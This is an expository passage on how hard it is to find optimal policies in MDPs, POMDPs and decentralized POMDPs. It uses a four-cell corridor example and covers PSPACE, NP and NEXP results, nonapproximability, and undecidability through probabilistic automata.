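# How hard it is to find optimal policies under partial observation and decentralized control

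## Policies, beliefs and measures of difficulty

Planning under partial observation means choosing actions well without seeing the full state of the world. For example, a robot may have an exact map of an office building but be unable to tell which corridor it is in. Control theorists, operations researchers and computer scientists all model such problems with a random process that moves between states, one or more agents whose actions influence those moves, observations that give partial information about the state, and a numerical reward. An agent needs a policy, which is a rule that specifies an action for every sequence of observations it might receive.

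The computation needed to find the best policy when the state is hidden depends on how many agents act and for how long. For one agent with a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. For one agent with no final step, it is undecidable. For two or more agents who share a goal but not their observations, and who act for a fixed number of steps, it is NEXP-complete. These labels come from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they require. Undecidability and NEXP-completeness rule out a fast general algorithm, while PSPACE-completeness does so only if a widely held conjecture is true.

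### Three models and one corridor

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses an example small enough to work by hand. A corridor has four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with a star on cell 3. A robot can try to move east or west. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the robot the opposite way, but a robot that hits an end wall stays where it is. The starred cell looks different from the other three, which look alike. The robot starts on one of the three blank cells, each equally likely. To add a score, suppose the robot earns one point for every step that ends on the star.

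If the robot could read its cell number, the corridor would be a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a table P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, note that this is a property of the model rather than of the system it describes, because if the last few states matter, the modeller can include them in an enlarged state.

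The robot cannot read its cell number, so the corridor is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP adds a set of observations and a table O(o | a, s′) giving the probability of observation o when action a leads to state s′. The corridor has two observations, "star" and "blank".

Suppose a second robot joins the first in the corridor, and the pair earns one shared point whenever exactly one of them ends a step on the star. Each robot sees only its own cell and cannot tell the other what it sees. This is a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues define it as a model in which each agent has its own actions and observations, while the transitions and the single reward depend on what all the agents do. A Dec-POMDP with one agent is a POMDP, and a POMDP whose observations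 reveal the state is an MDP.

The horizon, T, is the number of steps over which rewards count. An agent's history is the sequence of its own observations and actions so far. A policy maps every possible history to an action, and a joint policy consists of one policy for each agent. The value of a policy is its expected total reward over T steps.

Randomizing brings no gain, because every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has at least one optimal joint policy that is deterministic (Aras, Dutech and Charpillet, 2007, *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*). A deterministic policy needs only the agent's observations as input, because the agent can reconstruct its own past actions from them (*An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs*, 2014).

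### What one agent needs to remember

A belief is a probability distribution over states. Suppose that the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o. Bayes' rule gives its new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each next state after the action. The factor in front multiplies this by the probability of the observation in that state, and the denominator makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

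In the corridor the robot starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3). After it tries to move east, but before it looks, the probabilities of cells 1 to 4 are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. It then sees a blank cell, which rules out cell 3. Dividing the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives the new belief (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). If the robot tries east again and sees another blank cell, the belief becomes (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736), so it has probably been pushing against the east wall.

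The robot's best action depends on these numbers. With T = 3, always going east earns 0.774 points on average. The best policy earns 1.156 by going east, going east again after one blank, and going west after two blanks. (If the first move hits the star, the robot steps off and then tries to step back.) A rule that uses only the latest observation can't distinguish one blank from two, because the latest observation is "blank" in both cases.

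However, the agent can store its belief instead of the history. Suppose that two histories lead to the same belief with the same number of steps left. Both histories then give the same probabilities for the present state, and future states and rewards depend on the past only through that state. Any plan for the remaining steps therefore has the same expected reward after either history. Statisticians call a summary like the belief a sufficient statistic. It lets a planner treat the POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs, but the simplification is limited because the set of possible beliefs is a continuum.

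The argument does not hold for a team. In the two-robot corridor, robot 1's reward depends on what robot 2 does next, which depends on what robot 2 has seen. A distribution over the two positions does not include what robot 2 has seen. Each agent has to reason about the information the others might have and, as Aras and colleagues stress, about the policies they would use.

### Counting policies

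With two possible observations, an agent has one possible history before its first action (the empty one), two before its second and four before its third, which adds up to 2^T − 1 histories for horizon T. A policy assigns one of two actions to each history, so there are 2^(2^T − 1) policies. With |A| actions and |O| observations, the number of policies is |A| raised to the power (|O|^T − 1)/(|O| − 1). With two such agents, the number of joint policies is the square of this.

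| Horizon T | Histories per agent | Policies for one agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10^18 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10^308 | about 10^616 |

This growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent. Some authors count more policies because they let the policy depend on the agent's own actions as well as its observations. The formula in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) gives 21 histories and about 2.1 million policies for T = 3 in the corridor. Most of these policies differ only in what they prescribe after actions the agent would never have taken, so there are only 128 distinct behaviors.

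A problem can have many possible policies and still be easy to solve. If the robot could see its cell, a policy would assign an action to each cell at each step. For T = 3 there would be 4,096 such policies, compared with 128 when the cell is hidden. A planner can find the best one without checking them all. It computes the value of the best last action in each cell, uses those values to find the best action one step earlier, and works back to the start. This takes 24 calculations, one for each combination of cell, action and step. Because the number of policies is a poor measure of difficulty, the theorems use a different one.

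### Complexity classes

Complexity theory mostly studies yes-or-no questions. The usual way to turn planning into one is to fix a number K and ask whether some policy earns at least K, which is called the threshold problem. In the corridor with T = 3, the answer is yes for K = 1.1 and no for K = 1.2. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering the threshold problem, so a proof that the threshold problem is hard applies to both.

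Problems fall into classes according to how the required resources grow with the length of the input:

- P: an algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input length.
- NP: every yes-answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: an algorithm solves the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
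- EXP: an algorithm solves the problem in exponential time, at most 2 to the power of a polynomial in the input length.
- NEXP: every yes-answer has a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

When an agent has no observations, its policy is just a list of T actions. A good list is a certificate, because anyone can check its value by computing the state probabilities step by step from the starting distribution. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that this version of the problem is NP-complete. The problem is P-complete when the agent sees the state.

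Completeness is defined using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that converts every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so anyone who can solve B can also solve A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. For classes above P, "fast" means polynomial time; for P itself, the reduction may use only logarithmic memory.

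Each class in the list contains the ones before it: P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP. Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP. Most believe that P also differs from NP and that EXP differs from NEXP, but they have proved neither. Nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE. A PSPACE-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = PSPACE, which almost no one expects. A NEXP-complete problem is known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, and if EXP and NEXP differ, it has no exponential-time algorithm either.

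Claims from the autumn of 2026 do not change this picture. In October OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying many small logical conditions at once. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that this would not show P = NP, because a running time can grow more slowly than an exponential and still outgrow every polynomial. Independent researchers were still examining the algorithms in late November. That month both companies also released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP concerns the size of arithmetic circuits, and P versus NP remains open.

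A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it has. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If the program stops, running it will show this, but while it is still running there is no general way to tell whether it ever will. Planning with a finite horizon is always decidable, because there are finitely many policies and a computer could in principle evaluate them all. This method fails when there is no horizon, because the list of policies is then infinite.

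These are all worst-case results, which describe how the difficulty of the hardest instances grows with input size. A single instance, even a huge one, may still be manageable. For example, the travelling-salesman problem is NP-complete in its yes-or-no form. Yet Eurasia Review recounts that Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in 2003, and that by May 2004 researchers had proved that no shorter one exists, using the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer. POMDPs can also be easier than their worst case. In principle every policy might be the best for some belief, but Kaelbling and colleagues report that this seems rare and that a planner can usually discard many policies early.

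Measures of difficulty also depend on how an instance is written down. Bernstein and colleagues require the horizon to be smaller than the number of states. Without some such condition, a horizon of one million adds only seven digits to the input while the histories run to a million steps, so a bound that is polynomial in the input length need not be polynomial in the horizon.

### Writing, evaluating, finding and following a policy

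"Solving" a POMDP can mean several tasks, and they differ in cost.

A policy written as a table needs one entry per history, which in the corridor means 1,023 entries for T = 10 and about 1.1 trillion for T = 40. Some policies have a much shorter description. Kaelbling and colleagues extract "plan graphs", in which each node is labeled with an action and each arrow with an observation, so the agent only has to keep track of its current node. They knew of no way to bound in advance the size of the best graph relative to the size of the problem.

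Evaluating a policy means computing its expected reward. Write π for the policy, a for its first action and π_o for what remains of it after observation o. The value over t steps from state s is then

V_t(s, π) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) O(o | a, s′) V_{t−1}(s′, π_o)

with the sum running over next states s′ and observations o. The work grows with the number of histories and not with the number of policies. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, put the cost for N agents in proportion to the number of states times |O|^(NT). In the one-robot corridor with T = 10 that is on the order of 4,000 operations, against some 10^308 policies one might want to evaluate. A short description does not make evaluation easy, however, because the policy still has to meet exponentially many histories. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that evaluating a small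 policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE that covers questions about whether more than half of a huge set of possible computations end in "yes".

The main theorems classify the problem of finding the best policy, which is PSPACE-complete for one agent. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the search for the best small policy at NP^PP, which roughly means guessing a small policy and then solving a PP problem to check it.

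Following an optimal policy online can be hard, even though the agent encounters only one history and needs one action at a time. Updating the belief takes little computation when the model lists its states explicitly, but choosing the best action for that belief may take much more. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that an agent limited to polynomial time and memory while it acts most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy in general, even with unlimited time to compute beforehand. It would have to store the precomputed answers, and a full table of them does not fit in its memory.

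## One agent with a fixed deadline

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the threshold problem is PSPACE-complete for one agent with a finite horizon. Their proof combines an algorithm that needs little memory with a reduction that turns logical formulas into POMDPs.

### Walking through the histories

The possible histories of a POMDP with horizon T form a tree. In each of T rounds, the agent takes one of |A| actions and receives one of |O| observations. In the corridor, each round multiplies the number of branches by four, so there are about a million branches when T = 10 and about 10^24 when T = 40. No computer could store the larger tree, but a planner doesn't need to store it.

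Several sequences of states usually lie behind one branch. A robot that has seen "blank, blank" may be in cell 1, 2 or 4, and it has to take the same action in all three cases. The planner therefore treats these cases as a group and describes the group by a list of weights. The weight w(s) is the probability, given the actions so far, that the agent has received exactly these observations and that the process is now in state s. If the agent takes action a and observes o, the new weights are

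w^{a,o}(s′) = O(o | a, s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) w(s)

which is the belief update without the division. Write F_k(w) for the best expected reward over the k remaining steps, counted with these weights. Then F_0(w) = 0 and

F_k(w) = max over a of [ Σₛ w(s) R(s, a) + Σₒ F_{k−1}(w^{a,o}) ]

The planner evaluates this formula depth first. It follows one branch down to the deadline, records the reward, backs up a step and tries the next observation. Once it has the total for an action, it keeps the larger of that total and the best one so far, and erases everything below. At any moment it stores one list of weights and a few running totals for each level of the tree. For the corridor with T = 10, that is about ten lists of four numbers. The running time is still exponential because the planner visits every branch.

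The numbers must also stay short. Brice, Cano and colleagues write out a walk of this kind for a more general problem in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), and prove that all the payoffs share a denominator of polynomial length. In the corridor, every weight after k moves is a whole number divided by 3 × 10^k, so a weight after ten moves needs about 35 bits.

The walk uses one level of memory per step, so it stays within polynomial memory only if T is polynomial in the length of the input. Brice and colleagues ensure this by writing the horizon in unary, so a horizon of T takes up T symbols. They know of no result that settles the complexity when the horizon is written in binary. The walk also relies on the fact that a single agent's best action after one history does not depend on what it would do after a different one, which is not true of teams.

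### Turning a formula into a POMDP

The hardness proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas. These are statements about true-or-false variables, each introduced by "for all" or "there is", followed by a list of clauses that must all hold. Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The reduction converts a formula with m clauses into the following game:

1. A random draw selects one clause, each with probability 1/m. The agent does not learn which.
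2. The variables come up in the order of the formula. The agent's action sets each "there is" variable. A fair coin sets each "for all" variable, and the agent sees how it lands.
3. After the last variable, the agent pays 1 if the selected clause is false and 0 if it is true.

The state only needs to record the selected clause, the position in the list of variables, the last coin result and whether an earlier value has made the clause true. The number of states is therefore a small multiple of m times the number of variables, so a computer can write the game down quickly.

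If the formula is true, the agent can choose its variables so that every clause holds however the coins land, and its cost is zero. If the formula is false, then for every policy some sequence of coin results leaves at least one clause false. With u coins, that sequence has probability 2^−u, and the draw selects a false clause with probability at least 1/m. Every policy then has an expected cost of at least 1/(m · 2^u), so a policy with zero expected cost exists exactly when the formula is true.

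For the formula "for all y there is an x with (x or y) and (not x or not y)", the coin sets y first. The agent sees the result and sets x to the opposite value. This makes both clauses true, so the policy has zero cost.

Swapping the quantifiers gives "there is an x such that for all y, (x or y) and (not x or not y)", so the agent has to set x before the coin lands. If it chooses true, the clause (not x or not y) fails when y comes up true. The draw selects that clause half the time and y comes up true half the time, so the expected cost is 1/4. If it chooses false, (x or y) fails when y comes up false, and the expected cost is again 1/4. Every policy therefore has an expected cost of 1/4, including those that randomize between the two choices.

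The problem is hard because the clause is hidden. An agent that could see the clause in the second game would set x to true for (x or y) and to false for (not x or not y), and it would incur no penalty even though the formula is false. The game would then be an MDP with few states, which a planner can solve in polynomial time. An agent that can't see the clause needs values that satisfy all the clauses at once, which is also what makes the formula true.

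### Preparing in advance and acting fast

The formula game also explains why unlimited preparation is not enough to make a fast agent act optimally. Suppose a designer stores the results in a string D of polynomial length, and the agent runs a fast program that reads D and the history so far and returns an optimal action. Corollary 1 of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis rules out such a scheme in general unless PSPACE equals the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

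That level contains questions of the form "is there a short string D such that, for every short string u, a fast check succeeds?" Dropping "for every u" gives NP. Allowing more alternations between "there is" and "for every" gives higher levels, all inside PSPACE. Most theorists expect each level to be larger than the one below.

The proof applies the hypothetical program to the formula game. The formula is true exactly when some string D makes the program satisfy every clause for every sequence u of coin results. If the formula is false, no such D exists because no policy satisfies every clause for every u. This condition has only two quantifiers, "there is a D" and "for every u", however many alternations the formula had. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so all of PSPACE would collapse to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

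The corollary rules out any method of preparation that can supply a short string and a fast program for all POMDPs. Some games still have a short rule, such as "Set x to the opposite of y."

Finding only the best next action is just as hard. We can add an opening move to the formula game in which the agent either leaves at a cost of 1/8 or stays and plays. The best first action is to stay with the true formula, where playing has a cost of 0, and to leave with the swapped formula, where playing has a cost of 1/4. For a general formula, setting the cost of leaving to half of 1/(m · 2^u) distinguishes true formulas from false ones in the same way. A fast method for always finding the best first action would therefore also decide every quantified formula quickly. To choose even one action, the agent has to know how well the rest of the game can go. It could find out by repeating the tree walk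 at every step, which fits in its memory but takes exponential time.

### Settling for less than the optimum

In these games, the optimal values for true and false formulas can be extremely close. With 50 clauses and 20 coins, the reduction guarantees a difference of only one part in 52 million. A loss that small would rarely matter, so the reduction leaves open whether a nearly optimal policy is easier to find.

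*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) proves that, for any fixed fraction such as a tenth or a thousandth, a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the optimal value of every POMDP with non-negative rewards to within that fraction only if P = PSPACE. The theorem concerns the value rather than the policy because a policy may be too long to write down in polynomial time.

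The proof requires a game in which true and false formulas lead to very different rewards. It uses a theorem by Shamir that converts any PSPACE question into a formula game against coin flips. For any chosen constant c, the player can win with probability above 1 − 2^−c if the answer is yes, but only with probability below 2^−c if the answer is no.

In the POMDP, the agent and the coins first set all n variables. The process then goes through the formula clause by clause, and the agent has to give the values again. The agent could change its answers, and storing all the original values would take an exponential number of states, so the process stores the value of just one randomly chosen variable, hidden from the agent. If the agent contradicts that value, it gets no further reward. A single changed answer often goes undetected, so Lusena and colleagues chain k copies of the game together,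 and an agent that keeps changing its answers eventually loses its future rewards.

They show that the optimal value exceeds k(1 − 2^−c) if the answer is yes and is at most k · 2^−c + 2n if the answer is no. With n = 10, c = 4 and k = 1,000, these bounds are 937.5 and 82.5. An algorithm that guaranteed a tenth of the optimum would return at least 93.75 for yes and at most 82.5 for no, so its result would distinguish the two cases.

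Guaranteeing a result within a fixed number of points of the optimum is no easier. If all rewards are multiplied by 1,000, an error of 5 points in the new problem is an error of 0.005 in the old one. This argument requires that rewards have no upper bound. Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko found an exception in 1996, which Lusena and colleagues discuss. If the agent's reward is its probability of reaching a goal, and at most q states share any observation, then for each fixed q an algorithm can come within a constant of the optimum in polynomial time. In the corridor q is 3, because three cells look blank.

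Like other worst-case results, the theorem of Lusena and colleagues leaves room for fast algorithms that come close to the optimum on many POMDPs.

### When observations are simpler

The formula game uses coins that the agent sees and a clause that it doesn't. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, October 2026) shows how hard the problem is when observations have a simpler structure. The table combines the paper's results with older ones and assumes that the input lists every state and that the horizon is in unary.

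| What the agent observes | Threshold problem |
|---|---|
| The state at every step | P-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| At each step, either the exact state or nothing | NP-complete |
| Any observations, but nothing random after the start | NP-complete |
| Any observations, with some chance of seeing the exact state at every step | PSPACE-complete |
| Any observations | PSPACE-complete |

If the agent observes nothing, the formula game has no coin flips, and the agent sets every variable itself without knowing the clause. A plan with zero cost must therefore set the variables to values that satisfy all the clauses. Finding such values is 3-SAT when each clause has three terms.

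An example for the third row is the corridor robot with a positioning device that reports either the exact cell or nothing at each step. With T = 10, the robot has about 2.4 million possible histories. But a reported cell makes everything before it irrelevant, and the robot knows the actions it has taken since. So its policy only has to depend on the last cell reported, the time of that report and the current time, which gives 190 entries. Bovy and colleagues use this to show that a short certificate exists.

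In a problem with deterministic transitions and observations, the agent is uncertain only about the starting state. Each observation either rules out some starting states or adds no information, so the tree of relevant histories can't have more branches than there are states.

The fifth row describes what researchers call revealing POMDPs. One might expect frequent sight of the exact state to make planning much easier, since the belief collapses to a single state each time. To prove otherwise, Bovy and colleagues take the formula game and let the agent see the true state with probability 1/2 at every step. There is still a chance that it never sees the state, and a policy with zero cost has to be right in that case too. With 20 steps, however, that happens about once in a million runs. The proof shows that an exact answer is hard to find, but it gives little reason to think that a good approximation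 is. (When there is no deadline, revealing the state matters more, because it makes some otherwise undecidable questions decidable.)

### Policies with little memory

A designer can also simplify the policy. The most restrictive choice is a memoryless rule, which assigns one action to each observation. In the corridor with T = 3, suppose the robot treats its start as a blank. The best deterministic memoryless rule goes east on a blank and west on the star, and it earns 0.988 points, compared with 1.156 for the best policy overall. With a clock, the robot can earn the full 1.156 by following the fixed plan "east, east, west", which uses no observations.

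Finding the best deterministic memoryless rule is NP-complete. Lusena and colleagues describe a reduction from 3-SAT in which the process goes through the clauses and shows the agent the name of one variable at a time. The agent answers "true" or "false". If an answer makes the clause true, the process moves on to the next clause. If none does, the process ends with no reward. An agent that gets through all the clauses earns 1. Because a memoryless agent always gives the same answer to the same name, its rule is an assignment of values to the variables.

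Every rule in this game earns either 0 or 1, so finding a rule that earns at least a fixed fraction of the best rule's reward is NP-hard, whatever the fraction. Finding a rule that does at least as well as the average rule is also NP-hard, because in a satisfiable game only rules that earn 1 do that well.

Adding a limited amount of memory doesn't change the complexity class. A finite-state controller has a set of memory states and updates its memory state after each observation. Pairing each process state with each memory state gives the states of a larger POMDP, in which the controller is memoryless. Bovy and colleagues use this construction to show that the search is NP-complete for controllers that also have a clock. The construction also makes a controller easy to evaluate, unlike the more general small policies in *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*.

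Randomizing can help a controller without a clock. In the corridor, the best memoryless rule goes east on a blank with probability 0.989 rather than 1, which raises the expected reward slightly, from 0.98767 to 0.98780. The exact probability contains the square root of 11.2, so it can't be written as a fraction and can't serve as a short certificate in the usual way.

Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, showed that the threshold problem is NP-hard even for "blind" controllers, which draw an action from the same distribution at every step without using observations or memory. Their process has no final step, but later steps count for less. The result depends on letting the controller randomize, because there are only |A| deterministic blind controllers and a planner can try them all.

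Their proof uses a graph in which each action moves the agent to a vertex, and the agent is penalized if that vertex is its current one or adjacent to it. The best controller chooses with equal probability among the vertices of a largest set with no edges between them, and finding the size of such a set is NP-hard.

The controller problem is in PSPACE, but it may not be in NP. Vlassis and colleagues proved that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots, √c₁ + … + √cₙ, is at most a given integer d. The sum may be so close to d that comparing them takes a great many digits. Nobody has proved that the square-root problem is in NP, so proving that the controller problem is in NP would settle a question that has been open since the 1970s.

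### Compact descriptions

All these results assume that the input lists every state, but planners often describe a problem by its features instead. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) gives the example of building a sand castle, where two yes-or-no facts, "there is a moat" and "there is a castle", define four states. Twenty such facts define about a million states. A full transition table for one action then has about 10^12 entries, while the description by features may still fit on a page.

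A short description makes the problem harder relative to the length of the input. Littman and colleagues report that planning is EXP-complete even when the agent sees everything, or PSPACE-complete if the deadline is polynomial in the length of the description. With such a deadline, the problem remains PSPACE-complete when the state is hidden. The planner can't store a weight for every state, but it can recompute each one by summing over sequences of states one at a time.

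Lusena and colleagues proved that even approximating the optimum to within a fixed additive error is EXP-hard for compactly described MDPs. Since P and EXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this.

Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, classified problems by many combinations of policy type and description. The hardest of these problems need exponential memory. They include the problem of one agent with hidden states, a compact description and an exponentially distant deadline, which belongs to a class that contains NEXP. A comparison between one agent and a team is therefore fair only if both problems are described in the same way.

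### Several possible environments

The agent may also be unsure which model is correct. It might have n candidate models, with no probabilities assigned to them, and want the policy whose worst result across the models is as good as possible. In the corridor, let T = 1 and suppose that the robot starts in cell 2 under one model and in cell 4 under the other. Going east earns 0.9 from cell 2 but 0.1 from cell 4, and going west does the reverse. Either action alone guarantees only 0.1, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees 0.5 on average. Randomizing can therefore be necessary to get the best guarantee, although with a single model it never improves on the best deterministic policy.

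Brice and colleagues proved that the threshold problem is still PSPACE-complete. An optimal policy never has to mix more than n deterministic policies. A planner can guess these one action at a time, using the same kind of tree walk, and store only each policy's payoffs in the n models.

Among the simpler problems, Bovy and colleagues found that planning with no observations stays NP-complete, as does planning with deterministic transitions and observations. But planning for an agent that sees the state at every step goes from being in P to being PSPACE-complete, even if the models differ only in how they label the states. The same label can then belong to different clauses of the formula game in different models, so the agent cannot tell from the label which clause it faces.

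With one model, finding the best memoryless rule with a clock is NP-complete. With several models, it is complete for the existential theory of the reals, a class between NP and PSPACE whose standard problem is deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The polynomials arise because a memoryless agent has to randomize separately at each step. It can't toss one coin at the start and base all its later actions on the result, so the probability of a sequence of actions is a product of separate unknowns.

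Enough memory removes this complication when there are no observations. A controller with at least n memory states can draw one of n plans at the start and remember which one it drew. Bovy and colleagues show that finding the best controller is then NP-complete. If the memory may be smaller, say n/2 states, the problem is again complete for the existential theory of the reals, so in this case giving the agent more memory makes its policy easier to find.

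## One agent with no deadline

An agent that observes nothing and has a fixed horizon faces an NP-complete problem. If the same agent has no deadline, no algorithm can decide in general whether it can reach a goal with at least a given probability. The proof uses probabilistic automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963.

### Probabilistic automata

A probabilistic finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a starting state and some accepting states, and a finite alphabet. Each letter has a table of probabilities for moving from one state to another. The automaton reads a word, which is a finite sequence of letters, and moves at random according to each letter's table. For an automaton A, A(w) is the probability that it is in an accepting state after reading w.

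Every such automaton is also a POMDP in which the letters are the actions and the agent sees the same observation after every step. One extra action, "stop", leads to a goal from an accepting state and to a dead end from any other state. Because the observations carry no information, a policy is just a word, as Fijalkow notes in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (2017). An agent that plays the word w and then stops reaches the goal with probability A(w). The value of the automaton is the smallest number that no A(w) exceeds. Sometimes no word attains this value, but ever longer words can approach it.

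An automaton with three states can represent fractions of any precision, because the probabilities of its states can encode a whole word. In one of Fijalkow's examples, the automaton leaves its starting state with probability 1/2 at each letter. It moves to an accepting state if the letter is 1 and to a rejecting state if the letter is 0, and then stays in that state. A 1 therefore adds 1/2 to the acceptance probability if it is the first letter, 1/4 if it is the second and 1/8 if it is the third. The word 101 has acceptance probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, which is the binary fraction 0.101.

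### From the halting problem to an automaton

The emptiness problem asks whether any word has an acceptance probability of at least a given threshold. Azaria Paz proved in 1971 that it is undecidable. A shorter proof, which Fijalkow presents, starts from Post's correspondence problem. An instance of that problem is a list of pairs of bit strings, such as

(1, 101), (10, 00), (011, 11)

The task is to choose pairs in some order, with repeats allowed, so that joining the left-hand strings gives the same string as joining the right-hand ones. Here the order 1, 3, 2, 3 works, because both sides give 101110011. No algorithm can decide in general whether a solution exists. For any program, one can write down pairs whose only solutions spell out a complete, halting run of that program, so an algorithm for Post's problem would solve the halting problem.

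The automaton has one letter for each pair. A fair coin at the start selects one of two copies of the three-state automaton. One copy reads the left-hand strings, and the other reads the right-hand strings with its accepting and rejecting states swapped. If x and y are the binary fractions of the two joined strings, then

A(w) = ½x + ½(1 − y)

which equals 1/2 exactly when x = y. (The strings "1" and "10" stand for the same fraction, and a small adjustment to the construction removes this ambiguity.)

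A larger automaton can turn "equal to 1/2" into a threshold. It runs two independent copies of this automaton on the same word and accepts if the first copy accepts and the second rejects. Its acceptance probability is A(w)(1 − A(w)), which is at most 1/4 and equals 1/4 only if A(w) = 1/2. Some non-empty word therefore reaches the threshold 1/4 exactly when Post's problem has a solution. In the example, pair 1 alone gives 0.2461, pairs 1 and 3 give 0.2498, and the full solution gives 0.25.

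The automata don't have to be large. Blondel and Canterini (2003), in *Undecidable Problems for Probabilistic Automata of Fixed Dimension*, converted k pairs of strings into an automaton with two letters and 6k + 4 states. Post's correspondence problem is undecidable for seven pairs, so emptiness is undecidable for 46 states. This holds for both "at least" and "more than" the threshold. They did not expect 46 to be the minimum, and they knew of no algorithm even for two states.

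Rote (2024) went further in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* and proved undecidability for a single fixed automaton of 11 states, where only the starting distribution varies. In POMDP terms, no algorithm can answer the question for every initial belief of the agent, even when the process is fixed.

### A gap that no algorithm can detect

Ruling out near misses such as 0.2498 does not make the problem decidable, as Anne Condon and Richard Lipton showed in 1989. Even if we know that either some word has an acceptance probability above 2/3 or every word has one below 1/3, no algorithm can tell in general which is true.

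Lipton's *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness* (2009) explains the main idea of the proof, which uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer that stores two whole numbers and can still run any program. The agent's word is supposed to be a record of a halting run, repeated many times. To check this, the automaton must compare numbers of any size, such as n and m in a block of n letters a followed by m letters b. It can't count that far, but it can flip coins as it reads.

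For each block, the automaton runs four games. Two of them flip n + m coins each, one flips 2n coins and one flips 2m coins. A game is won if all its coins come up heads, so the automaton only has to remember whether it has seen a tail. The chances of winning, added up within each group, are approximately

- for the two games with n + m coins: 2 · 2^−(n+m)
- for the games with 2n and 2m coins: 2^−2n + 2^−2m

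These are equal if n = m. If n and m differ by d, the second sum is larger by a factor of (2^d + 2^−d)/2, whichever number is larger. A small counter can check that n and m leave the same remainder when divided by 1,000, so unequal numbers that pass this check differ by at least 1,000 and the factor is at least 2^999. The automaton keeps reading blocks until one group has won 100 times. If the other group has no wins by then, the numbers are almost certainly unequal. Wins are extremely rare, so the record must be repeated an enormous number of times, which is possible only because there is no deadline.

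Fijalkow gives a simpler construction that magnifies a small advantage. It starts from an automaton for which we want to know whether A(w) > 1/2 for some word w. In the new process, the action "check" sends the agent to a left or right side with equal probability, without telling it which. Playing w followed by "end" then keeps the agent where it is with probability A(w) if it is on the left and 1 − A(w) if it is on the right, and otherwise returns it to the start. A second "check" takes the agent from the left to the goal, from the right to a dead end, or from the start into a new round.

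Suppose that A(w) = 0.51 and the agent plays w 100 times between checks. It is then about 55 times as likely to be on the left as on the right, so it eventually reaches the goal with probability about 98%. More repetitions bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1. If no word has A(w) > 1/2, the left is never more likely than the right, and the agent's chance is at most 1/2. An algorithm that could distinguish a value of 1 from a value of at most 1/2 would therefore solve the emptiness problem. Success is very slow because almost every round ends back at the start. With 100 repetitions, the agent needs about 3 × 10^29 rounds on average.

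The numbers 1/3 and 2/3 are not special. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, note that the same holds for ε and 1 − ε with any fixed ε below 1/2, so even 0.01 and 0.99 are impossible to tell apart in general. Requiring the agent to have finite memory does not help, because playing any one word takes only finite memory. (A limit on the size of the memory does help, as with the controllers in the previous section.)

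### Objectives without a deadline

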